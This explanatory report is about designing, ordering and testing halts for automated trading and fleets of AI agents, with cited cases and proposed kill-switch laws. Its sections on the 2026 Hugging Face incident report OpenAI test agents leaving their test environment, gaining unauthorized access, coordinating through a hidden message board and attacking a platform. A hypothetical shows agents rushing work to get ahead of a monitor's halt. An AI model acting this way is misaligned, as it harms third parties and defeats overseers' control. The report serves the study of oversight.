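China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it on the fourth trading day. A 5% fall in its index of 300 large stocks halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. According to Chen and colleagues, the index reached both thresholds on the first day, 4 January. After the first halt, its loss grew from 5% to 7% in only seven minutes. On 7 January the index reached both thresholds again, and the trading session lasted 30 minutes in total.

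The thresholds may have been too low for such a volatile market. Hui Chen argues this in an interview with Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, and recommends wider limits for China than for the United States. The small gap between the thresholds may also have mattered. When trading resumed after the first halt, investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next day.

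New York's halts in 1997 had a similar design. The second threshold was less than three percentage points beyond the first, and reaching it at that hour also closed the market for the day. The working group reports a common view that this may have added to the selling after the first halt. Neither case shows what prices would have done without the rule, but both fit the model, in which investors fear a long halt more than a short one.

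### March 2020: four halts and two readings

The current American thresholds were first reached in March 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic caused four trading halts in ten days, all at the 7% threshold.

| Date | Time of the halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
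| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. After each halt ended, every stock in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes, and second-to-second price swings soon subsided. The swings might have subsided anyway, which weakens the evidence that the halts calmed the market. In Chen's view, the market showed no obvious signs of dysfunction as it neared the threshold and would probably have been fine without the halts.

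The group also found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It pointed out that prices kept falling after every halt, so they were not especially drawn to 7%. On 11 March the index fell just over 6% without reaching 7%, and on 16 March it came within a percentage point of 13% before recovering some of its losses. In 2016 a government advisory committee had suggested returning the first threshold to 10%, partly because of China's experience. The one person who served on both the committee and the group agreed that the 2020 data gave no reason to raise the threshold.

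Price falls after a halt are weak evidence of whether fear of the halt sped up the decline before it. WFE, the global association of exchanges, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of what the magnet effect predicts. The exchanges have an interest in showing that their halts work, but this finding concerns trading before the halt, which is where the effect would appear. The MIT Golub Center, by contrast, noted that prices appeared to fall faster as they neared the threshold.

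*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the Chen model, includes a test on S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey reports that as the market moved closer to a threshold, volatility and trading rose and sharp falls became more likely. Volatility also rose faster near the threshold. These patterns match the model, but large falls tend to come with high volatility and heavy trading even without a circuit breaker.

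Both sides have very little data. Between the start of the single-stock bands in 2013 and the working group's report, the S&P 500 fell by 6% or more on only five days, all between 9 and 18 March 2020. On three of the four days with a halt, the futures had already hit their own limit overnight, and the index reached 7% within six minutes of the opening. On the fourth day, 18 March, the market approached the threshold over a couple of hours of normal trading.

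The evidence from 2020 is about 15-minute halts, and the working group drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold, which has never tripped. The magnet effect should be strongest at that threshold, because a trip would keep investors from trading for the rest of the day, as in the model.

Studies of other markets are also divided. Some exchanges forbid trades beyond a certain price instead of halting the market. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) cites studies that found a magnet effect near such limits in Korea and Taiwan, including one of 439 Taiwanese stocks. A study of US Treasury bond futures found that prices tended to move back from the limit instead. Price limits provide far more cases to study than market-wide halts do, but investors at a price limit can still trade if someone accepts the permitted price, so they may fear being locked in less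 than investors facing a halt.

The March halts also show that a restart can trip other breakers. After trading resumed, many individual stocks moved out of their price bands and halted again. On most of the four days, rising prices caused more of these halts than falling prices did, so the halts were partly interrupting the market's recovery. The problem was worst after the halt on 16 March, which came one second after the opening, before most large stocks had completed their opening auctions.

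### Korea's frequent halts in 2026

The first circuit breaker for South Korea's main share index, the KOSPI, trips at a fall of 8%. On 6 November 2026 it tripped three minutes after the opening and stopped trading for 20 minutes. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) counts this as the Korean exchange's tenth circuit breaker of the year. India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker as South Korean Markets Reel* (2026), a brokerage's summary, implies that the KOSPI had only six such halts before 2026.

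The number of halts shows that markets can routinely hit a threshold meant for emergencies when normal price swings grow. On 15 October, for example, trading halted after the KOSPI fell more than 8%, and the index closed down 7.57%, according to UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026). The number of halts is not evidence of a magnet effect, however, because the market was unusually volatile.

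Korea also has a milder halt that applies only to computer-driven trading. *Sell-side sidecar activated on Kospi after index futures post steep fall* (Han, 2026) describes how this "sidecar" worked on 2 February. Futures on Korea's 200 largest stocks had been down more than 5% for at least a minute, so the exchange blocked program sell orders for five minutes, though people could still sell. On 7 July the sidecar was triggered at 10:23 a.m., but the market kept falling and trading halted completely at 1:51 p.m. A five-minute pause can interrupt programs that react to one another's orders, but it does little to stop a fall that lasts all day.

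UA.News adds that American funds holding Korean shares may keep trading while the Seoul market is halted. The funds' prices can then diverge from the value of the shares, which nobody can observe until trading in Seoul resumes.

### Which other agents could anticipate a halt

An agent can cause a magnet effect only if it knows roughly where the threshold is, can tell how close the signal is to it, loses something by being halted, and can do its work earlier. The German inverters had a fixed threshold and measured the frequency themselves, but they had no goal that a halt would interfere with. Trading programs can meet all four conditions, and so might an AI agent that plans ahead, if its instructions or past halts reveal the threshold.

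Suppose the invoice agents in the firm with 1,000 agents have the task of paying as many invoices as possible by 5 p.m. They know they will halt if the anomaly score passes 0.9. When the score rises, they hurry to pay the remaining invoices before the halt. The burst of payments looks unusual, so it raises the score further.

Let u be the rise in the score from the original trouble and k the extra rise that hurrying adds for each unit of increase. The first response adds ku, the response to that adds k²u, and so on. If k is less than 1, the total rise is

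u + ku + k²u + … = u / (1 − k).

If trouble lifts the score from 0.80 to 0.85 and k is 0.6, the total rise is 0.05/0.4 = 0.125. The score reaches 0.925 and the agents halt, although the original trouble alone would have left it well below the threshold. If k is 1 or more, each rise causes another at least as large, until the agents halt or can't work any faster.

The agents could instead slow down to avoid a halt, as WFE found that stock traders did, which would make k negative. At k = −0.6, the same trouble raises the score only to about 0.83. A firm can't tell from market evidence which reaction to expect, because the reaction depends on what the agents are trying to achieve. Agents built on one model would probably react in the same way at the same time, which would strengthen either effect.

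The firm can reduce k by making it harder to work ahead. The limit of 25 invoices an hour already does this if the gateway enforces it by delaying extra payments. If the limit instead halts any agent that exceeds it, hurrying leads to more halts. The firm can also make a halt less disruptive for the agents by extending their deadlines and keeping their places in the queue.

Keeping the threshold secret would help only until the agents had seen a few halts, and it would make it harder for staff to predict when the fleet will stop. Changing what triggers the halt may work better. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* found that in its model, a halt based on volatility had milder side effects than one based on price. Chen similarly advises regulators to look for direct signs of disorderly trading, since a large price drop may just reflect bad news.

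How well a halt works also depends on why prices fall. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated programs trading with one another and found that price limits and circuit breakers curbed falls about equally well when they had the same price range and time window. It concluded that circuit breakers should be preferred only for single stocks whose price falls because of mistaken orders. In the firm, this would favour halting only the agents that issue bad orders.

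## Halts ordered by people

An automatic halt can respond only to what its designer chose to measure. When agents go wrong in some other way, a person has to stop them. Stopping them takes five steps, any of which can delay the halt.

| Step | Question to answer | What can delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Is something wrong? | Warnings that nobody reads, or too many at once |
| Attribute | Which agents are causing it? | Shared accounts, or agents and damage in different companies |
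| Decide | Is stopping them worth the cost? | No rule on when to stop or who may decide |
| Order | How do we stop them? | Missing access, or tools that the fault has disabled |
| Confirm | Have they stopped? | No independent view of what the agents are doing |

### Knight Capital: 45 minutes in 2012

On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the American brokerage Knight Capital traded for about 45 minutes before staff stopped it. The trades cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the incident. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

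The program was a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of its eight servers and missed the last one. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so the eighth server started running the old function. An untested change in 2005 had stopped Power Peg from registering when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second.

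Knight had a warning almost 90 minutes before the market opened. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in one of Knight's accounts. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, and its figures lagged in heavy trading. By the end, Knight held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. At that average pace, the account would have passed its limit in about a second, so only an automatic halt could have enforced it.

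Staff then had trouble finding the source, because the account collected positions from several systems. They had no procedure for such an incident, so they tried to repair the router while it was still trading. One of the first things they did was remove the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This spread the fault, although undoing the latest change is often sensible, because those servers also still held Power Peg. New orders now triggered it on all eight servers.

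Knight's staff could have disconnected the router without diagnosing the fault. This would have interrupted customer orders, but the faulty trading was costing Knight an average of about $10 million a minute. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. It also noted that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A standing instruction to disconnect the router whenever it traded more shares than customers had ordered would have settled the decision in advance.

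The firm with 1,000 agents could write similar instructions that specify who may halt the agents doing each job. A needless halt of all 400 invoice agents costs $40,000 in the earlier example, so the firm could let any employee on duty order one. A needless halt of the server agents costs $900,000, which may justify calling a manager first, as long as someone with authority can always answer within a few minutes.

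### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face: nine days in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Unlike at Knight, the people who saw the damage did not work for the company causing it. The timeline below combines *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) with *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (Tom's Hardware), which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal.

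| Date in July | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | Hugging Face detects the attack and ends it two days later |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces that autonomous agents have attacked it, without knowing whose they are, and OpenAI contacts it about the attack |
| 19 | OpenAI investigates how agents gained extra access inside its own systems, and starts to revoke credentials |
| 20 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it has found, and learns that Hugging Face has already done so |

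OpenAI realized only from that last exchange that the two companies were investigating the same incident. It had tried to complete a halt, and it learned from the reply whose agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on 21 July.

Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions by the agents over four and a half days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). That is almost three actions a minute, over a longer period than the usually cited dates of 11 to 13 July. The rate is approximate because Hugging Face corrected the duration in later edits, which Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes. On 30 July, Hugging Face was also still correcting its account of which third parties had been involved.

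Hugging Face could end the attack without knowing who was behind it, because a victim can shut an intruder out of its own systems. But only OpenAI could stop the agents from attacking someone else, and it had not connected the attack with its tests. The NCSC's advice to make agents' traffic easy to trace back to their operator is meant for this situation.

OpenAI might have noticed the incident sooner with monitoring it already had. It states in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe, which implies that the test ran without them. The report also includes a plan to centralize incident response.

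Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The analysis therefore leaves out the following week, when OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. Outsiders still rely mainly on the company's account of why attribution took so long.

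### When every agent asks for help at once

People also become a bottleneck when agents stop and wait for human approval. On 20 December 2025, a power failure blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go.

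Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also reports that requests for confirmation spiked and that slow answers added to congestion. Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

The cars read the signals correctly, and each one was being cautious when it asked for help. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests when it had fewer cars, and says they worked well in smaller outages. This time, a larger outage caused many cars to ask the same group of people for help at once.

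Waymo gives no figures for requests, staff or waiting times, but an example shows how fast such a queue grows. Suppose 1,000 agents ask for help within five minutes, and 20 reviewers each take one minute per request. The reviewers answer 100 requests in those five minutes and need another 45 minutes to answer the remaining 900.

If requests arrive at a steady rate of a per minute and reviewers answer s per minute, request number n arrives after n/a minutes and gets its answer after about n/s. Its wait is

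n(1/s − 1/a).

With a = 200 and s = 20, that is 0.045n minutes. The average agent waits about 22 minutes and the last one waits 45.

This problem doesn't show up on a quiet day. If each of the 1,000 agents asks for help once in an eight-hour day, about two requests arrive each minute, and the 20 reviewers are busy only a tenth of the time. Keeping up with the surge would take 200 reviewers, and nearly all of them would be idle on a normal day.

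Duplicate requests can make the queue longer. Suppose any agent that has waited ten minutes sends its request again, and the reviewers cannot recognize duplicates. With these figures, 778 agents send a second request. After answering every original request, the reviewers spend another 39 minutes answering duplicates, while any new emergency waits behind them.

Before Waymo published its account, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning such requests were inadequate, and that delays could spiral beyond what a shortage of staff would cause. Waymo has since confirmed the backlog, but not its cause.

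Smith also pointed out that some of the stranded taxis were blocking others. If reviewers answer the request from the car at the back first, that car still cannot move. They need to see the cars as one system and free the one at the front first.

### Answering once for the whole fleet

Most of the 1,000 requests have the same cause, so reviewers should not have to answer them separately. If software groups 950 of them as the same question, one reviewer can examine a few examples and answer them all. The other 19 reviewers can handle the remaining 50 as they arrive, and nobody then waits more than a few minutes.

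One wrong answer now affects 950 agents. If reviewers err 2% of the time, answering separately for each agent would produce about 19 mistakes. A single answer for all of them produces the same number on average, but it has a 98% chance of causing no mistakes and a 2% chance of causing 950. The firm can reduce this risk by having another reviewer look at different examples, or by sending the answer to 20 agents and watching them for a minute before sending it to the rest.

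Requests that look identical may also need different answers. During the San Francisco blackout, police officers directed traffic at some intersections, so "treat the dark signal as a four-way stop" would have been the wrong answer there. Software that groups requests therefore has to compare the surroundings as well as the question.

As a remedy, Waymo is giving its whole fleet information about regional power outages so that the cars can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should prevent many requests from the cars, but it also gives them another shared signal that could be wrong.

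Agents also need a rule for what to do when no reviewer answers. If each agent waits two minutes and then follows its default, 956 of the 1,000 agents in the example without grouping would follow their defaults before a reviewer got to them. In a surge, the choice of default therefore determines what happens in nearly every case.

The default should bring the agent to a safe state. For a payment, that means not sending it, but waiting is more dangerous for a car. According to Smith, a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not arguably should not count as "level 4", the industry's category for cars that can reach a safe condition without human help. By default, a car should leave the lane and park, and the operator has to plan for hundreds of cars looking for a space at the same time.

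### Rules that give someone the power to stop

So far, the company running the agents has ordered the halt. Lawmakers have started to ask whether the law should require companies to be able to halt their agents, and whether a government should be able to order a halt.

The EU's AI Act covers only whether people are able to halt a system. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to give human overseers a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules, so this requirement will not apply before December 2027. Article 14 does not itself give regulators the power to halt a system. It also sets no limit on how many agents one person may oversee, although the Waymo case suggests that the number matters.

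A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would give the federal government its own power to order halts. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, and shut the system down completely.

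The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and would have to consider a graded response, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether these measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

In an emergency, the Secretary could order a company to take any of these actions after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill requires the order to be proportionate to the incident, but does not repeat the duty to consider critical infrastructure for emergency orders. That is a weakness, because the harm to hospitals or power companies depends on what they are running on the day of the order, which nobody can know when writing the rules.

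Under the bill, the company would have to tell the government that it had carried out the order, and the government would then verify this through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data. The company would also have to preserve the model and its records, and warn users where practicable. Fines could reach up to $2 million a day for breaking the act's general rules and up to $20 million for disobeying an emergency order. The larger fine is about 15 times the daily revenue that the smallest company covered earns from these systems.

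Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsor the bill. Congress's official record lists it as H.R. 9917, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a switch, but would let the companies decide when to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to speed the bill through by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul objected, as reported in Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a delay. The bill could still go through the ordinary process, but no vote had been scheduled, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill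 on Wednesday*.

### California's proposal

California is considering a state power to halt AI models. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. On 18 September 2026, he ordered officials and outside experts to reconsider the idea. The order asked for recommendations by 16 November, including on how an independent organization could keep verifying that a shutdown switch works, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The order itself did not require a switch, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) explains.

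A report recommends that California be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The power is meant for cases in which a company refuses to contain its system (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes the proposed conditions for ordering a shutdown. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people will lose control of a model. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the danger, and withdraw the order once the danger has passed. The state would then have to investigate each case. A developer could ask a court to suspend the order, but the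 order would apply in the meantime.

The federal bill allows an order only after an incident. Incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage, as well as events that need not have harmed anyone, such as a system interfering with its own shutdown. California's version could allow an order earlier, based on a prediction, which makes it more useful if the prediction is right but also more likely to cause unnecessary halts. Unlike the federal bill, it also specifies when an order ends.

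None of this is law yet. The California Legislature returns on 7 December 2026, and CalMatters reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority". Anthropic welcomed the report's contribution on independent evaluation but took no position on the shutdown power in the statement CalMatters quotes.

### What a central authority could add

Lieu argues that the government needs clear authority and a clear process for shutting down dangerous models (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). As with the data centres that left the grid, halting and not halting hurt different people. A developer loses revenue if its model is halted, while others may bear most of the harm if the model keeps running. An authority could also receive reports from several victims and recognize a common source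 that none of them could see alone.

These powers help mainly when a company knows about the danger but will not act. Knight wanted to stop its own losses but did not know how. A federal official would first have had to learn of the problem and consult two others, which would probably have taken longer than the 45 minutes the trading lasted.

The Hugging Face attack is a harder test because it prompted the sponsors to introduce their bill. The attack had ended by 13 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its agents until 20 July, so the government would not have known before then which company to send an order to. The bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident after they become aware of it, so OpenAI could have waited until 4 August. California's report proposes a 48-hour limit for the state's own reporting rules, which would have made the deadline 22 July, still more than a week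 after the attack ended.

The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, but that exclusion probably would not apply to such an attack. OpenAI was testing its agents at the time, but the bill describes this kind of testing as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. A company facing a shutdown order would still have a strong incentive to argue that the exclusion applies.

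### The cost of stopping a model that others rely on

An order to shut down a widely used model stops many firms' agents at once, including those that were working well. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this as a business continuity concern, and IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* adds that critical services may depend on the model.

Suppose 5,000 firms run their agents on one model and a needless halt costs each of them $1 million, or $5 billion in total. Suppose also that an attack would do $1 billion in damage, California law's financial threshold for a catastrophic risk. Under the rule that compares the costs of the two errors, a complete shutdown is worthwhile only if the probability of the attack exceeds 5/(5 + 1), or 83%. If officials can trace the danger to one customer, suspending that customer costs $1 million and is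 worthwhile at any probability above 0.1%.

Moving firms to an earlier version of the model could also make a halt cheaper. If that prevented nine-tenths of their losses, the needless halt would cost $500 million, and the probability needed to justify one would fall to 33%. But the earlier version might have the same fault if the developer trained both versions in similar ways. The figures leave out deaths, which would justify a halt at a much lower probability.

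Senator Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Under the House bill, a hospital using such software would not have to, because the duties fall on large AI companies. But the software would stop working if the government shut down the model it ran on. An ordinary outage would have the same effect, so the hospital needs a way to continue without the model whether or not Congress passes any of these bills.

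### Misuse of the switch

A government could use a shutdown power against a company for political reasons, or on weak evidence. Under the House bill, a company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. If the Secretary did not respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court, and the Secretary would have to report to Congress on every order.

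Keeping a halt in force until an official lifts it suits a real emergency, because a slow official cannot put a dangerous system back into service. If the order was a mistake, the same rule keeps thousands of firms without their agents while nobody in the government is looking at the case. An order that expired after a few days unless an official renewed it would reduce this harm, but it would let a dangerous system restart if the official missed the deadline.

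Someone outside the government could also misuse the switch by forging an order or planting false evidence of an attack. Either might halt a model for all its customers at once. A developer can guard against forgery by calling the agency back on a known number before acting. The call adds a few minutes to a process that already takes much longer.

### Copies that no order can reach

A developer can stop a model on its own servers, but not copies that other people have downloaded or stolen. Jason Rebholz, co-founder of the agent-monitoring company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal off switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the whole internet. He recommends that firms control their own agents and defend themselves against everyone else's.

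His objection applies to a switch for all AI, which none of these proposals would create. The House bill requires each large company to be able to stop its own systems. This ability would be useful against a dangerous model that only its developer runs, but it would do little once the model had spread.

Model copies that a developer cannot shut down can also help defenders. Tom's Hardware reports that Hugging Face ended the July attack with help from a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. If the defenders had depended on a model covered by a shutdown order, the order could have disabled their tools along with the attackers'.

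## Testing a halt before it is relied on

Most halts go unused for months, so the firm has to test them deliberately to find out whether they will work when a detector or a person orders one. A team would normally start with tests that cannot disturb the business, such as replaying old data, and finish by halting real agents.

### Why testing agents one at a time is not enough

Suppose the firm tests each of its 1,000 agents alone and finds that each trips falsely about once in 1,000 hours. The result would be the same whether the agents trip at different times, about one an hour across the fleet, or all together about every six weeks. To distinguish these cases, the firm has to record many agents at the same time.

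Testing each agent alone also hides how a halt affects the others. In the earlier example of ten server groups, the website stays up if it loses any one group but goes down if it loses three, so a team that halted each group in turn would record ten successes and miss the failure.

Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that the traditional rules for checking banks' models do not cover cases where every agent passes its own test but the agents together produce an outcome nobody intended. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is an example, because it involved communication between agents that a test of one agent would not have revealed. OpenAI had meant about 1,200 agents to work separately. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, METR found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized message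 board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

### Replaying past data

The easiest test is to run the detector over recorded signals and see when it would have tripped. The team can repeat this at several thresholds in an afternoon. Suppose the firm has two years of anomaly scores, and staff know of six real faults in that period. As before, a needless halt of the fleet costs $1 million and a missed fault costs $4 million.

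| Threshold | Needless halts | Real faults caught | Cost of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 31 | 6 of 6 | $31 million |
| 0.80 | 11 | 6 of 6 | $11 million |
| 0.90 | 3 | 5 of 6 | $7 million |
| 0.95 | 1 | 3 of 6 | $13 million |

The limit of 0.9 has the lowest cost, but one more missed fault would have raised its cost to that of 0.8. Six faults are also too few to show that a detector is reliable. A detector that misses 39% of faults still has a 5% chance of catching six in a row, so even catching all six at 0.8 is weak evidence.

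The team should choose the threshold on one part of the record and check it on another, such as the last six months. Otherwise the threshold will look better than it is, because the team picked it to fit the same faults it is tested on. The replay also has to feed in each score at the time the agents originally received it. A database may since have filled gaps or corrected late values. Modgil's replays of a coding agent also showed that timing alone can decide whether a monitor trips.

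Staff also have to work out when each fault began, which may be well before anyone noticed it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs of AI agents and found that they became visible a median of five recorded steps after they entered. If the firm dates a fault from its first visible symptom, a detector that trips just before that symptom will look early, even though the agents have been working on bad data for some time.

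A replay becomes unreliable after the breaker first trips, because the recorded scores come from agents that kept working, and a real halt would have changed what followed.

### Simulating shared faults

In a simulation, the team can let the halt take effect and see what happens next. The model of the fleet must include the agents' queues, limits and restart rules, as well as faults that strike many agents at once, which simulators can easily leave out. *MA-Mesh* (2026), a system for repairing teams of AI agents, was tested with three kinds of fault: stopped agents, altered prompts and corrupted messages. Its combined test draws these faults independently for each agent.

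A simulator that draws each agent's faults independently is a good test of scattered faults, but it almost never produces a large joint failure. If each of 1,000 agents has a 10% chance of a fault, about 100 fail in each run, and runs with more than 150 failures are extremely rare. To test a joint halt, the simulator has to draw the shared fault first and then apply it to every agent that relies on the faulty signal.

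The simulation also needs realistic figures for how agents respond to bad input. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly individual language-model agents pass on an error, then combined these measurements to predict the effect on the whole team. The predictions ranked test conditions well. For three models, the correlation between predicted and actual ranks was 0.83 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect. Across ten subject areas, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, and the predicted sizes of the effects could be wrong even when the ranking was good. Such a simulation is therefore better for finding the weakest design than for forecasting how many agents will halt.

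A simulation includes only the faults its designers thought of. To foresee the data-centre disconnections in Virginia, a designer would have had to model the utility's repeated attempts to restore a broken line.

### Shadow mode and the rule of three

In shadow mode, the detector runs on live data and records when it would trip, but doesn't halt any agents. This gives the first direct evidence of how often the detector would trip falsely under current conditions. It also shows how many agents would have tripped in the same minute.

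The team then has to decide how much a clean record proves. Let p be the probability of a false trip in an hour. If the hours are independent, the probability of n hours without one is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np).

If p is the chance of a false trip in any given hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours falls below 5% when np exceeds about 3. After n clean hours, the team can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. To show that false trips happen less than once in 10,000 hours, the team needs 30,000 clean hours, or about three and a half years.

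A thousand agents gather 30,000 agent-hours in 30 hours, but only 30 hours of evidence about the feed they all share. That is enough to show only that the feed causes a joint false trip less than once every ten hours, which is almost no assurance. The firm therefore can't finish the test over a weekend.

The table applies the rule to a clean month of 720 hours for a fleet that the firm split into ten cells with separate feeds.

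| Source of a false trip | Evidence after a clean month | Rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that strike agents separately | 720,000 agent-hours | Below one in 240,000 agent-hours |
| Faults that strike one cell's feed | 7,200 feed-hours | Below one in 2,400 feed-hours |
| Faults in software that all the feeds share | 720 hours | Below one in 240 hours, or ten days |

Even these limits are too low, because neighbouring hours resemble each other. A month that does not include the end of a quarter gives no evidence about the quarter-end rush. If one false trip occurs, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

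*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) shows one way to handle this gap in the evidence. It uses test runs to estimate how often each agent fails, then calculates how often a voting group would fail under different assumptions about the share of failures with a common cause. A firm can do the same and check whether its design is still acceptable at the worst plausible share.

Shadow mode also does not show how a halt would affect the business, because nothing stops. Nor can it show whether agents would rush their work to get ahead of a halt, since they have no halt to anticipate.

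### Injecting faults into the shared feed

Rare faults take years to appear on their own, so the team has to create them. In *fault injection*, the team deliberately feeds the system a bad signal or disables a part to see how it responds. This tests whether the agents respond properly once a fault has occurred, which is easier to determine than how often faults occur.

Suppose the shared feed breaks about once a year. If the team injects 60 different feed faults and the fleet responds properly every time, the rule of three puts the probability of a bad response below 5%. The team can then expect a bad response less than once in 20 years. Showing the same thing from real faults alone would take 60 years without a bad response. The tests support this estimate only if the 60 faults resemble real ones and differ from each other. Software usually responds to the same fault the same way, so 60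 copies of one fault would count as little more than a single test.

The team should begin testing in a copy of the system with simulated banks and suppliers. The shared feed can fail in at least four ways.

| Fault | How to inject it | Proper response | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | Keep repeating the last score | A second signal exposes the stuck score | A quiet night looks like a stuck feed |
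| Delayed | Hold every score back for 20 minutes | Agents reject scores that are too old | Agents check when a score arrived instead of when the feed produced it |
| Missing | Cut the connection | Each agent follows the default for its job | All 1,000 agents ask for help at once |
| Wrong but plausible | Report 0.4 when the true score is 0.95 | A second signal contradicts the score | Nothing looks broken |

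Faults in which a tool works but returns poor data deserve the most tests. *AgentCheck* (2026) injected twelve kinds of fault into five setups of AI agents, with ten tests for each kind. When a tool failed outright, the setups passed an average of 8.6 to 10 of the ten tests, depending on the fault. When a tool returned poor data, they passed an average of only 4.2 to 5.2.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, found a similar difference in messages between agents. When part of a message was missing, 76% of the failures were silent, meaning that the team carried on without any immediate sign of trouble and later failed its task. None of the failures were silent when the last message carrying evidence never arrived or missed its deadline.

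How long a fault lasts matters too. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes a tool that injects permanent, temporary and intermittent faults, in a mix based on 57,240 discussion threads from open-source projects. Such threads are a good guide to common faults but not to rare shared ones, so a team testing a halt has to add those itself. Intermittent faults can be especially confusing, and one led Cloudflare's staff to suspect an attack at first.

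The team also has to confirm that each fault reached its target. Zhou and colleagues scheduled 16,200 runs with faults, but in 318 the fault never reached the intended message, and they left those runs out of their results. Counting such runs as passes would make a halt seem more effective than it is. The team also needs matching runs without a fault, because some agents fail anyway. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that records both kinds of run in the same format, so a team can compare them step by step.

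### Experiments on groups of language-model agents

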